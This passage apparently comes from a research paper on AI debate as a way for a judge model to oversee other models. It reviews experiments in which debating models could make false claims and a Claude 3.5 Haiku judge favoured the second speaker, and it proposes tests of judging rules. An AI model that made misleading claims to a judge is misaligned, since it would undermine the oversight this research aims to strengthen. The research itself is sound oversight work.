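No experiment has tested the prediction that taking turns reduces mistakes when the listener uses a suitable rule. Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats, but their debaters could write several paragraphs and make false claims, and their judges had no fixed rule for deciding which replies succeed. They found no difference between the formats, which is closer to what theory predicts when opposed sides can show all their evidence.

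The best sequential rule also accounts for the advantage of replying. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no such rule and, as expected, favoured the second speaker. But the opener's choice of side or a positional bias in the judge could also produce this result.

The largest gap is that the experiments can't show whether AI debate would be more accurate under a rule that a reply must address the opening point. Carro and colleagues encouraged relevant replies by telling debaters to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning, and Elasky and colleagues did so by requiring critics to assess the proposer's answer. But nobody told the judge in advance which replies would defeat which openings, or to treat a reply on another subject as an admission.

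The five-room dispute would make a simple test. Researchers could give two models the state of the rooms, let each present one true fact in turn, and have a third model judge. A judge who takes the facts at face value should make about 15 mistakes, and one who follows the best table of replies should make 3, provided both debaters know the table and argue well. Running each state once or twice would be enough to show a difference that large.

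A second version could test whether relevance itself matters. The researchers would describe the five facts as about two couples and a single person. In some debates, they would tell everyone that a reply wins only if it concerns the partner of the person just mentioned, and in others, that it wins only if it concerns someone from the other couple. With optimal play, both rules lead to 6 mistakes. If models did better with the first rule, it would probably be because relevant replies are easier for them to expect and interpret.
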